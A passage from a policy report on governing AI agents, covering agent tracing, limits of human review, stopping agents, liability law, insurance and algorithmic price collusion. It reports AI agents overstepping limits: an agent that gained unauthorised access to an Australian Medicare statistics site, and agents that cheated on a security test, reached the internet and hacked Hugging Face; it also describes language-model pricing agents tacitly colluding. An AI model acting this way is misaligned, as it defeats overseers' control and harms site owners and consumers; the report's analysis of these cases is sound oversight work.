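Logs may also be missing, particularly when people run agents on their own computers, where no company sees what the agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from whoever deals with such agents, but a report about an anonymous agent may not help an investigator much. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that have no registered ID but run through a vendor. An investigating authority places a distinctive "canary" in material the agent processes, and the vendor searches its own records for it. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. A more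 elaborate kind survives paraphrasing, and filtering it out also damages the agent's work. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, and it can't trace agents that run on their owners' machines because no vendor has records of them.

Certificates can fail too. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, apparently because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. A certificate for "safe" agents would likewise attract the least trustworthy applicants unless somebody checked the certifiers.

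There are serious objections to identifying every agent. A record that ties each one to a named person would also show what people read, buy and ask about. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked IDs to pick out valuable targets. They propose that a trusted intermediary hold the name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Citizens' privacy would then depend heavily on who sets those conditions. The case for binding an agent to a legal person is strong when the agent spends money or signs contracts, because the other side may need somebody to sue, but much weaker when it reads public web pages.

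### What one reviewer can check

Mandates leave some decisions to a person, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the person may approve actions without properly reviewing them. South and colleagues describe "prompt fatigue", in which users who are often asked for permission grant it without looking. Chan and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough, and to ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated. Hardly anyone reads a website's terms of service before accepting them, for example.

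Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to judge an agent's choice. Like the participants in Project Deal, an office manager who sees only one quote, for $2,280, has nothing to compare it with. Her approval would be more meaningful if she could see the two quotes the agent rejected, and if she could refuse without having to explain the delay.

The volume of work can make real approval impossible. In a hypothetical company, agents take 20,000 actions a day, and one person can properly check 200 of them in eight hours, spending 2.4 minutes on each. If that person had to approve all 20,000, each action would get about 1.4 seconds.

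Checking every action properly would take 100 people. One person could check a random sample of 200 actions, but would find only about 2 of the 200 harmful ones, even if they missed nothing in the sample. Suppose instead that software ranks the actions by risk and sends the top 1,000 to five people. If those 1,000 include 160 of the harmful actions and the reviewers catch three in four of them, they would find 120. The table applies this catch rate to all three methods.

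| Method (illustrative figures) | Reviewers | Actions checked | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Random sample | 1 | 200 | About 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 160 | 120 |

Five reviewers with a good filter find four-fifths as many harmful actions as a hundred reviewers without one. With the filter, 80 harmful actions still get through, 40 because the filter never flags them and 40 because the reviewers see them and let them pass.

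The result depends on how many harmful actions the filter puts in the top 1,000 and what share of those the reviewers catch, and a company may not know either number. If the filter puts only 60 harmful actions in the top 1,000, the same reviewers find 45. If the filter works but tired reviewers catch one in four, they find 40. A company can measure the reviewers' catch rate by slipping known bad actions into the queue and counting how many they stop. The test also shows whether reviewers are losing the skill to judge the work.

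Measuring the first number requires random checks of the actions that the filter passed. In the example, 40 harmful actions remain among 19,000, so a sixth reviewer who samples 200 a day would find about one every two or three days, even with perfect attention. That looks like a poor use of a salary, but nobody else in the company would be in a position to notice if the filter stopped working. If 150 harmful actions then got past it every day, the sixth reviewer would start finding about three every two days.

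At Wang's target rate of 5%, the payment checks would block or escalate 990 legitimate requests a day at a company with 19,800 of them, enough to occupy five reviewers before they looked at any harmful ones. If the filter raised more false alarms, reviewers would soon go back to approving requests in 1.4 seconds.

Counting actions also gives every harm the same weight, although one irreversible payment may matter more than a hundred clumsy emails. A better filter would multiply the chance that an action is harmful by the damage it could do, and hold the highest-scoring actions until a person decides whether to allow them.

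AI systems could take over some of the checking. Chan and colleagues expect that these systems may eventually be better at it than people, and note that language models already help find security flaws in real software. But running a capable model on every action costs money, and a company that uses a weaker one to save money gets weaker oversight. The supervising model may also share the faults of the model it supervises. In Project Vend, the chief executive agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised, and it mostly approved the generous treatment of customers that it was supposed to prevent. If an AI system reviews most actions, people still have to check a sample of its decisions, including its approvals.

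### Stopping an agent and reversing its actions

A reviewer who finds a harmful action needs a way to stop the agent. In Wang's design, the owner can freeze any agent at any time. The software accepts only freeze and unfreeze orders signed by the owner, so an agent under an attacker's control can't unfreeze itself.

Stopping a chain takes more care. If the office manager withdraws her mandate at 3 p.m., the sourcing and payment mandates should lapse with it, or the payment agent may carry on with an order that its superior has abandoned. The supplier must also check the mandate at the moment of payment, because if it relies on a saved result from 2:55, it will still take the money.

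Shops and other services may need to stop agents they don't own. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close in an emergency without interrupting human customers. One such emergency would be malicious instructions spreading from agent to agent. This works only if agents use the channels, and by late November 2026 agents were placing most of their orders on Forter's network through ordinary web pages instead.

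Undoing an action usually requires someone else's cooperation. Banks can void a fraudulent payment, and American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. Chan and colleagues would extend such "rollbacks" to other things agents do, but they expect resistance from merchants, who can't plan stock if orders are often reversed. Easy reversal could also make users and developers careless, because someone else would pay for the damage. Charging a premium for the right to reverse, or making the user pay the first part of any loss, would leave them with some of the cost.

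Physically injuring someone or leaking a document can't be undone, so actions that risk such harm have to be delayed before they take effect rather than rolled back afterwards. For example, a bank can hold a large payment to a new recipient for a day to give the account owner time to object, though this also delays legitimate payments.

Companies can set up review queues, freezes and some rollbacks on their own, and Chan and colleagues point out that these are useful even if few others adopt them. But agent IDs are of little use until many shops, banks and platforms recognise them. It makes sense for a firm to start with the controls it can run alone, though these mostly protect the firm itself. Outsiders benefit more from IDs and shared reporting, which no single firm has much reason to pay for.

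### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data early on 19 June, Australian time. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but OpenAI also places the breach in June.

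The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive". But the notice to the government went badly wrong.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. ABC News reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, two days before the prime minister,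 Anthony Albanese, told the public.

About 92 days therefore passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what had happened and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. The remaining nine days passed within the government. Better logging would not have fixed the problem, because OpenAI had the records all along. It examined them too late and was then slow to report what it had found.

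OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The prime minister's department (PM&C) found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* that both the timing and the method of disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and did not suit an unintended incident.

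The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". One argument for gentler treatment comes from aviation, where, Chan and colleagues note, confidential reporting encourages companies to share mistakes that might otherwise damage their reputation. But reports could be kept from the public while companies still had a duty to tell the organisation whose system an agent has entered, since that organisation has to close the security gap.

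If the notice deadline runs from discovery, a company that searches its logs slowly can still comply. Had the law required notice within three days of discovery, and if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the event. The rule would also need to set a deadline for developers to review what their agents did outside the company, and every agency would need a contact point where someone reads the message the same day.

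## Deciding who is liable when an agent does harm

A complete log can show what an agent did, but someone still has to decide who is liable for any harm. The best-known ruling on this concerned a few hundred dollars and a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

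In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

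A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and this was an easy case. The airline was dealing with its own customer, knew the correct policy and could afford to pay. Cases are harder when the victim is a stranger and every company involved was careful, or when the responsible company has no money.

### The accountability gap

Suppose a haulage company's dispatch agent sends a 30-tonne lorry over a family's private bridge, and the bridge collapses. The agent had the bridge's 10-tonne limit in its records, but there was no sign for the driver to see.

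The developer knew that its model sometimes loses track of numbers in long tasks, but not that anyone would use it to route lorries. A software firm built the dispatch product on that model and never heard about the weakness. The haulage company tested the product on 5,000 routes without finding the fault. All three contributed to the accident, and each can argue that it behaved reasonably.

Reed and colleagues say such cases arise because companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or don't realise they have created a risk. They add that some risks appear only when several companies' technologies work together. Under the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many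 AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. If that is right, the family may be unable to show that anybody was careless, and would then have to pay for the bridge.

The law has long dealt with harms that have several causes. A driver injured by faulty brakes doesn't have to find out which engineer made the mistake, because product liability lets the driver sue the car's manufacturer, which can then pursue its suppliers. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

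The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, gives the fullest account of this view for English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 and concluded that existing law can resolve most AI disputes. The statement is not itself law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

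A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that courts relax this requirement under an existing rule, "material contribution", when several parties each broke a duty of care and together caused a single harm. The claimant may then need to show only that one party's conduct contributed materially to the harm. Courts already apply the rule in industrial disease cases, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't apply it to AI.

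This answers the part of the argument about shared causes. The rule applies only to parties that broke a duty, so it doesn't help the family if no company was careless. The family would then need someone who has to pay without proof that they were careless, as an employer does when an employee commits a wrong. But the Taskforce holds that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own actions, because that liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and software is not one.

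If a human dispatcher had carelessly chosen that route, the haulage company would have had to pay, however well it had trained and supervised its staff. By replacing the dispatcher with an agent, the company may avoid paying. That leaves the family worse off and gives companies a reason to automate that is unrelated to how well the agent works.

English law makes an exception for duties that a party can't delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by AI even if the party was not negligent in using the AI. Workers and patients are therefore better protected than strangers like the family.

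Developers are the hardest to hold liable. The Taskforce considers that companies that make general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm from uses they couldn't foresee, although a firm that builds an application for a known purpose may owe a duty of care. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also considers the remaining liability gaps especially serious for model developers. The accountability gap is therefore narrower than the argument suggests, and arises mainly when an agent harms a stranger and nobody can prove carelessness.

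### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The law has detailed rules about when a principal must answer for an agent, but those rules are about people, not software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. A company can consent through the people who run it, but a computer program can't consent, so the *Restatement* treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways that nobody expected.

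In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland maintains that language models have not changed this conclusion. Drawing on British, Australian and American law, McCullagh argues that "AI agent" describes what the technology does, not its legal position. An AI system can't hold property, act as a trustee or take on the obligations of a fiduciary, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own.

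A human agent is a fiduciary, who must be loyal to the principal, avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest, account for the principal's money and pass on information the principal needs. Software can be built to behave this way, but it can't owe these duties. A travel agent who takes a secret commission from an airline has to hand it over to the customer. If an AI shopping agent steers its user towards a marketplace's own products, the marketplace keeps the profit unless the user can show that the marketplace itself owed them a duty of loyalty, which it may well have disclaimed in its terms of service. Lawmakers could close this gap by placing a duty of loyalty on companies that supply personal agents, which would also give users a remedy against the "shadow principals" that influence an agent's choices.

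A person who claims authority they don't have can be personally liable to anyone who relied on the claim. If an AI agent makes the same false claim to a supplier, the supplier can't recover anything from the agent, which is one reason for suppliers to insist on a signed mandate before doing business.

Software can still make binding contracts. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. According to Reed and colleagues, it makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way the user did not intend. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the rule is sensible. Under it, an ordinary customer who saw a low price at the checkout and reasonably took it for a sale could have held the newsroom vending agent's operators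 to that price, but the journalists who talked the agent into setting every price to zero could not.

The exception is harder to apply when software acts for both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the winning side's programmer knew when writing the program, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but if an agent works out its own bargaining strategy, a court may learn very little from the programmer's state of mind months earlier.

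### Comparing the rules

The table lists the main options for harm outside a contract, but the first row also covers contracts. The options can be combined, and most countries already use several.

| Rule | Who bears the loss | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent as a tool | The deployer for contracts; for other harm, whoever was careless, or else the victim | Needs no new law | Works best when the tool is predictable |
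| Treat it like an employee | The deployer, even if it took care | Victims keep the protection they had when people did the work | Courts need a test for a "careless" agent |
| Fault | The careless party, or the victim if nobody was careless | Rewards precautions | The evidence is inside the companies |
| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, even if they took care | The victim needn't prove carelessness | May deter useful systems |
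| Product liability | The manufacturer and others in the supply chain | Can reach developers | Rarely covers purely financial loss |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, and deployers through their premiums | There is money to pay victims | The insurer has to be able to price the risk |
| Legal personality | The agent's own funds, then the victim | May help when an agent has no known owner | Owners can keep the funds small |

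The employee rule would fill the gap in the bridge case most directly. A court could ask whether the agent's decision would have been careless if a human dispatcher had made it. Ignoring a recorded weight limit would clearly have been careless, so the haulage company would pay and could then try to recover the money from its software supplier. The test is less helpful when an agent makes a mistake that no person would make, or does a job at a speed no person could match.

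Fault-based liability has the advantage that a firm can avoid it by being careful, but fear of a lawsuit, like competition, can also push a firm to delegate to AI. According to Legal IT Insider, the Taskforce thinks professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to check its output, but also if they don't use AI where a competent colleague would have.

The Taskforce's view of defamation could discourage human oversight. Mishcon de Reya reports that a firm is more likely to count as the publisher of a defamatory statement if a person reviewed the AI's output before it went out, so a lawyer might advise a cautious company to review less. Skipping review won't always protect a firm, though, because it is also more likely to count as the publisher if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements as part of its business.

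In fault cases in California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under a state law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. They can still use other defences, including that they could not have foreseen the harm. The haulage company, for example, couldn't defend itself there by saying that the agent chose the route, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent properly. The law doesn't create strict liability, although people sometimes say it does.

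Strict liability has traditionally applied to unusually dangerous things, such as explosives and wild animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a related proposal from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who would treat AI systems much as medieval English law treated dogs. They sort systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Their "Pomeranians" are low-risk systems with clear owners, such as New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a "pit bull", which also has a responsible owner but needs closer regulation.

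Liability categories would have to depend on the task rather than the model, since the same general-purpose model can book restaurants in one firm and run the payroll in another. Making owners pay for every error also raises a fairness problem. A hospital whose triage system saved ten patients and harmed one would face a claim for the one and earn nothing for the ten. Compensating the injured patient may still be right, but the hospital might go back to a worse system that exposes it to fewer claims.

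### Product liability and its limits

The European Union has chosen product liability as its main response to harm from AI. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) took effect on 8 December 2024, but Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers older products.

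The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. The family with the bridge could claim from the software firm, and perhaps from the developer as the maker of a defective component.

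The directive would not cover many of the losses that agents cause in business. It covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a coding agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim, but a company that loses its accounts in the same way does not. A shopper whose agent pays too much for a bicycle has no claim either, and neither does a supplier that loses an order because a purchasing agent misread its quote. They have to rely on a contract, consumer law or negligence, and in negligence cases courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to people who have no contract with the defendant.

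In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove. It included a presumption that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

Britain is considering changes similar to the EU's. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim for personal injury and some property damage without proving fault, but lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to extend the Act to AI systems, however they are supplied, and to presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The Commission also wants to clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product, which matters when one firm adapts another's model. The consultation runs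 until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send recommendations to Parliament late that year.

### What British regulators expect of deployers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already treats an AI agent much like an employee, even though English law on compensation does not. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even when another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. Those fines come from the legislation behind the guidance, which dates from 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the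 guidance itself is not legally binding.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, takes the same position. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator has reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents. Naming a responsible manager in advance avoids a search for one after something goes wrong. But Reed and colleagues cite the FCA's Mills Review, which warns that delegation to AI may leave the regulator unable to identify who was responsible in practice. Punishing a named manager who had no real control over the agent will not make later agents safer.

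On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commission and the media regulator Ofcom published a joint statement on agents that work for individual consumers. The statement covers how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together, according to *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) from the DRCF, the forum through which the four coordinate. It is not new legislation. On 16 November the regulators followed it with a letter to ministers that also sets out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

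Coordination matters because one incident can involve several regulators. Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data from a streaming service. That could concern all four regulators. The customer would need to know which one to approach, and might still have to sue to get the money back. Regulators' powers help the family with the bridge even less, since they were never the haulage company's customers.

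### Legal personality and agents without owners

Some scholars would make the agent itself a legal person, able to own money, sign contracts and pay damages. Companies are already legal persons, though they aren't human beings. A supplier would know who had signed its contract, and victims could claim from the agent's funds without investigating which company had been careless. Britain's Law Commission raised the idea for some AI systems in a paper mentioned in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

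But an agent's money has to come from somebody, who would prefer to put in as little as possible. Under such a law, Air Canada's argument might have succeeded, leaving Jake Moffatt to claim from a chatbot with an empty account. Companies can also have no assets, but they have directors, who can be disqualified or sometimes made to pay. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold a minimum sum. The scheme would then work much like compulsory insurance, except that insurance leaves the owner liable for anything above the limit.

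Legal personality looks more useful for an agent that has no known owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that keeps publishing and collecting payments after the record of its owner is lost. Some owners might also hide their ownership to avoid tax, which would let their agents undercut competitors that pay it.

Fagan proposes using ordinary property law to assign such agents an owner. If the agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it belongs to them. If it runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, it goes to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. For agents that cost more to control than they earn, governments or charities could pay a bounty.

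A first-taker rule might tempt people to break into agents whose owners are just hard to find, so someone would have to check that an agent had been abandoned. People the agent harmed before it changed hands would also get little help from the new owner, so they would need a public compensation fund or something like it.

The Harvard group calls dangerous systems that nobody controls "wolves". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Farrar offers this incident as one version of a wolf, but OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so an identifiable company could answer for the damage. In the group's terms, they were closer to escaped pit bulls. Agents with no owner may become a serious problem, but they are a poor reason to let known owners transfer their liability to software.

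### When the deployer can't pay

Even a perfect liability rule does little if the liable party has no money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects safety.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $30,000 a year would halve the chance and so prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year. It is worth taking, and a wealthy deployer that had to pay for all the harm would take it.

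A deployer with only $1 million in assets can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. It expects to pay 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000 a year. The precaution would save it $5,000 and cost $30,000, so the deployer doesn't take it. The victims bear the other $90,000 of expected loss.

Those figures are based on strict liability. Under a fault rule, a deployer that took the precaution might owe nothing and so save the full $10,000, but that is still only a third of the precaution's cost.

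Now suppose the law requires every deployer of such an agent to carry $10 million of insurance, and that premiums equal the expected loss. The premium is $100,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it, so the deployer saves $50,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on the precaution. It wouldn't have bought this insurance voluntarily, because it would have paid $100,000 to protect itself from an expected loss of $10,000.

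Making the developer liable for whatever the deployer can't pay has a similar effect. The developer faces an expected loss of $90,000, which the precaution would cut to $45,000. If the developer can build the precaution into its product for $30,000, it will. If only the deployer can take the precaution, for instance by employing a reviewer, the developer can charge careless customers $90,000 and careful ones $45,000.

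| Rule | Deployer's yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Precaution taken? | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone is liable | $10,000 | $35,000 | No | $90,000 |
| Full insurance, premium based on risk | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes | None |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | $100,000 | $130,000 | No | None |
| Developer pays the rest, charge based on risk | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes | None |

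The third row shows how insurance can fail to prevent harm. If the insurer can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, it pays the victims but gives nobody a reason to prevent the harm. The insurer therefore needs reliable logs and the right to inspect them. A developer that charges customers according to their risk has the same problem, though it may see more of what they do.

The amount of cover matters too. With $2 million of insurance on top of its own $1 million, the deployer and its insurer have $3 million at stake. The precaution then saves $15,000, which is less than it costs. The deployer breaks even at $5 million of cover and gains only above that. A legislature that set a low minimum to spare small businesses could make them pay for insurance without giving them enough reason to take the precaution.

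Liability also affects whether a firm uses the agent at all. If the agent earns its deployer $40,000 a year, it is profitable while the deployer expects to pay only $10,000 for harm. Under full insurance, running it costs at least $80,000, so the firm would switch it off. That is the right outcome here, because the agent is expected to do more harm than good. However, large firms will find insurance easier to arrange than small ones, and some useful services may disappear because insurers lack the data to price their risks.

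Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles already combine insurance with liability further up the supply chain. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in a sensor or the software. A similar rule for high-risk agents would suit the bridge case well. The insurer would pay the family and then argue with the three companies, which it has far more money and expertise to do than the family has.

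Insurers of AI agents face a risk that car insurers mostly avoid, which is that all their customers could make claims at once. Suppose 10,000 deployers each pay the $100,000 premium. The insurer collects $1 billion a year and, if accidents happen independently, expects about 100 claims totaling $1 billion. But if all the agents run on one model, a single fault could affect every deployer in the same week. The claims would then total $100 billion, or 100 years of premiums. Insurers can limit their exposure to any one model, and developers can hold money in reserve, but neither is likely to cover a loss that large. Several governments already back private insurers against terrorism losses. If they did the same for AI agents, taxpayers would carry part of the risk, and their representatives would have good reason to demand a say in which agents firms may run.

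## Regulating markets in which agents buy, sell and set prices

Liability and insurance help people who know that an agent has harmed them. If four retailers' pricing agents stop undercutting each other and a shopper pays 40 cents too much for shampoo as a result, the shopper doesn't know it and wouldn't sue over 40 cents anyway. Over ten million bottles, though, customers lose $4 million. Harms like this are one reason governments set rules for whole markets instead of waiting for someone to bring a claim.

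### Why governments regulate markets

A monopolist, or a group of firms that behaves like one, can raise prices because customers can't buy elsewhere. Trade can also harm people who took no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Sellers often know things that buyers can't check, such as the history of a used car. One side may also be so much weaker than the other that it has little choice but to accept the terms, which is why many countries restrict what lenders and employers can put in a contract. Citizens can't solve these problems by shopping more carefully, so they elect governments that pass laws to address them.

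Agents make all four problems harder. Sellers' agents can respond to a rival's price cut within seconds, which gives sellers less reason to cut prices. If many firms use the same model, sellers that have never been in contact may behave alike, and one fault can affect the whole market and people outside it. The company that supplies a shopping agent can steer its choices, so a buyer may know less than both the seller and their own representative. When agents bargain with each other, the person with the weaker agent may get a worse deal without noticing.

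### High prices without an agreement

Economists study pricing in a simple test market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version in which four firms compete for 100 potential customers, selling similar products that cost $1 each to make. Competition brings the price to $1.33, and each firm earns about $8 a round. If all four charge $2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns about $20. But a firm that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns $34 and leaves each rival with $8.

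That price cut gains the firm $14 in the first round. If its rivals respond by competing, it then loses $12 in every later round, so after two rounds of retaliation it has lost more than it gained. A firm that cuts first gets a month of extra sales when managers review prices monthly, but almost none when agents check every minute. Prices can therefore stay high without any agreement between the firms, which economists call tacit collusion.

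Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would behave this way. Two GPT-4 agents, each pricing for one firm, played a two-seller version of the market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit. Nobody suggested cooperating or told them that the rival was a machine, and they could communicate only through their prices.

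The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set stressed long-run profit a second time, and the firms' profits came close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices. Agents given the first set also stated this when asked, so the wording affected prices even though it added no new information.

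To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had without it. Notes about undercutting led to lower prices. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

### Which models and markets keep prices high

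Prices depend on which agents are in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. "Patient" agents were instructed to value future profits, and "short-sighted" agents were instructed to value only the current round's profits. The table gives prices relative to the competitive level.

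| Sellers in the market | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% | −29% |
| Three patient agents | +36% | Not tested |
| Four patient agents | +11% | Not tested |
| Five patient agents | +3% | Not tested |
| Two patient agents told not to collude | Not tested | −29% |

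With DeepSeek, differences between the agents lowered prices substantially, and adding a fifth seller nearly restored competition. Prices stayed far higher with the newer GPT-5-mini, even when its agents differed. When instructed not to collude, GPT-5-mini agents complied but charged less than ordinary competition would produce.

Lee's results suggest that how well extra sellers protect customers may depend on which model the sellers use. Lee tested four cheap models from different companies in the four-seller market, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. Four DeepSeek agents captured only 24%, which fits the modest price rise that Keppo and colleagues saw with four sellers. GPT-5 nano captured none of the extra profit, but its customers also did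 badly because its prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Encouraging firms to use different models may therefore do little unless regulators know which models the firms are using.

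How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing programs end up charging close to cost in this market. Consumers got only 15% of the gains from trade when language-model agents saw a full record of their rival's prices and set a price every round. They got 95% when the agents received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds.

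In further tests, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the record roughly halved the price increase. Either measure looks easy for a regulator to impose, but they worked less well when the sellers had different set-ups. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices were lower than in a matching run where the agent could see its rival's prices, but still well above the competitive level.

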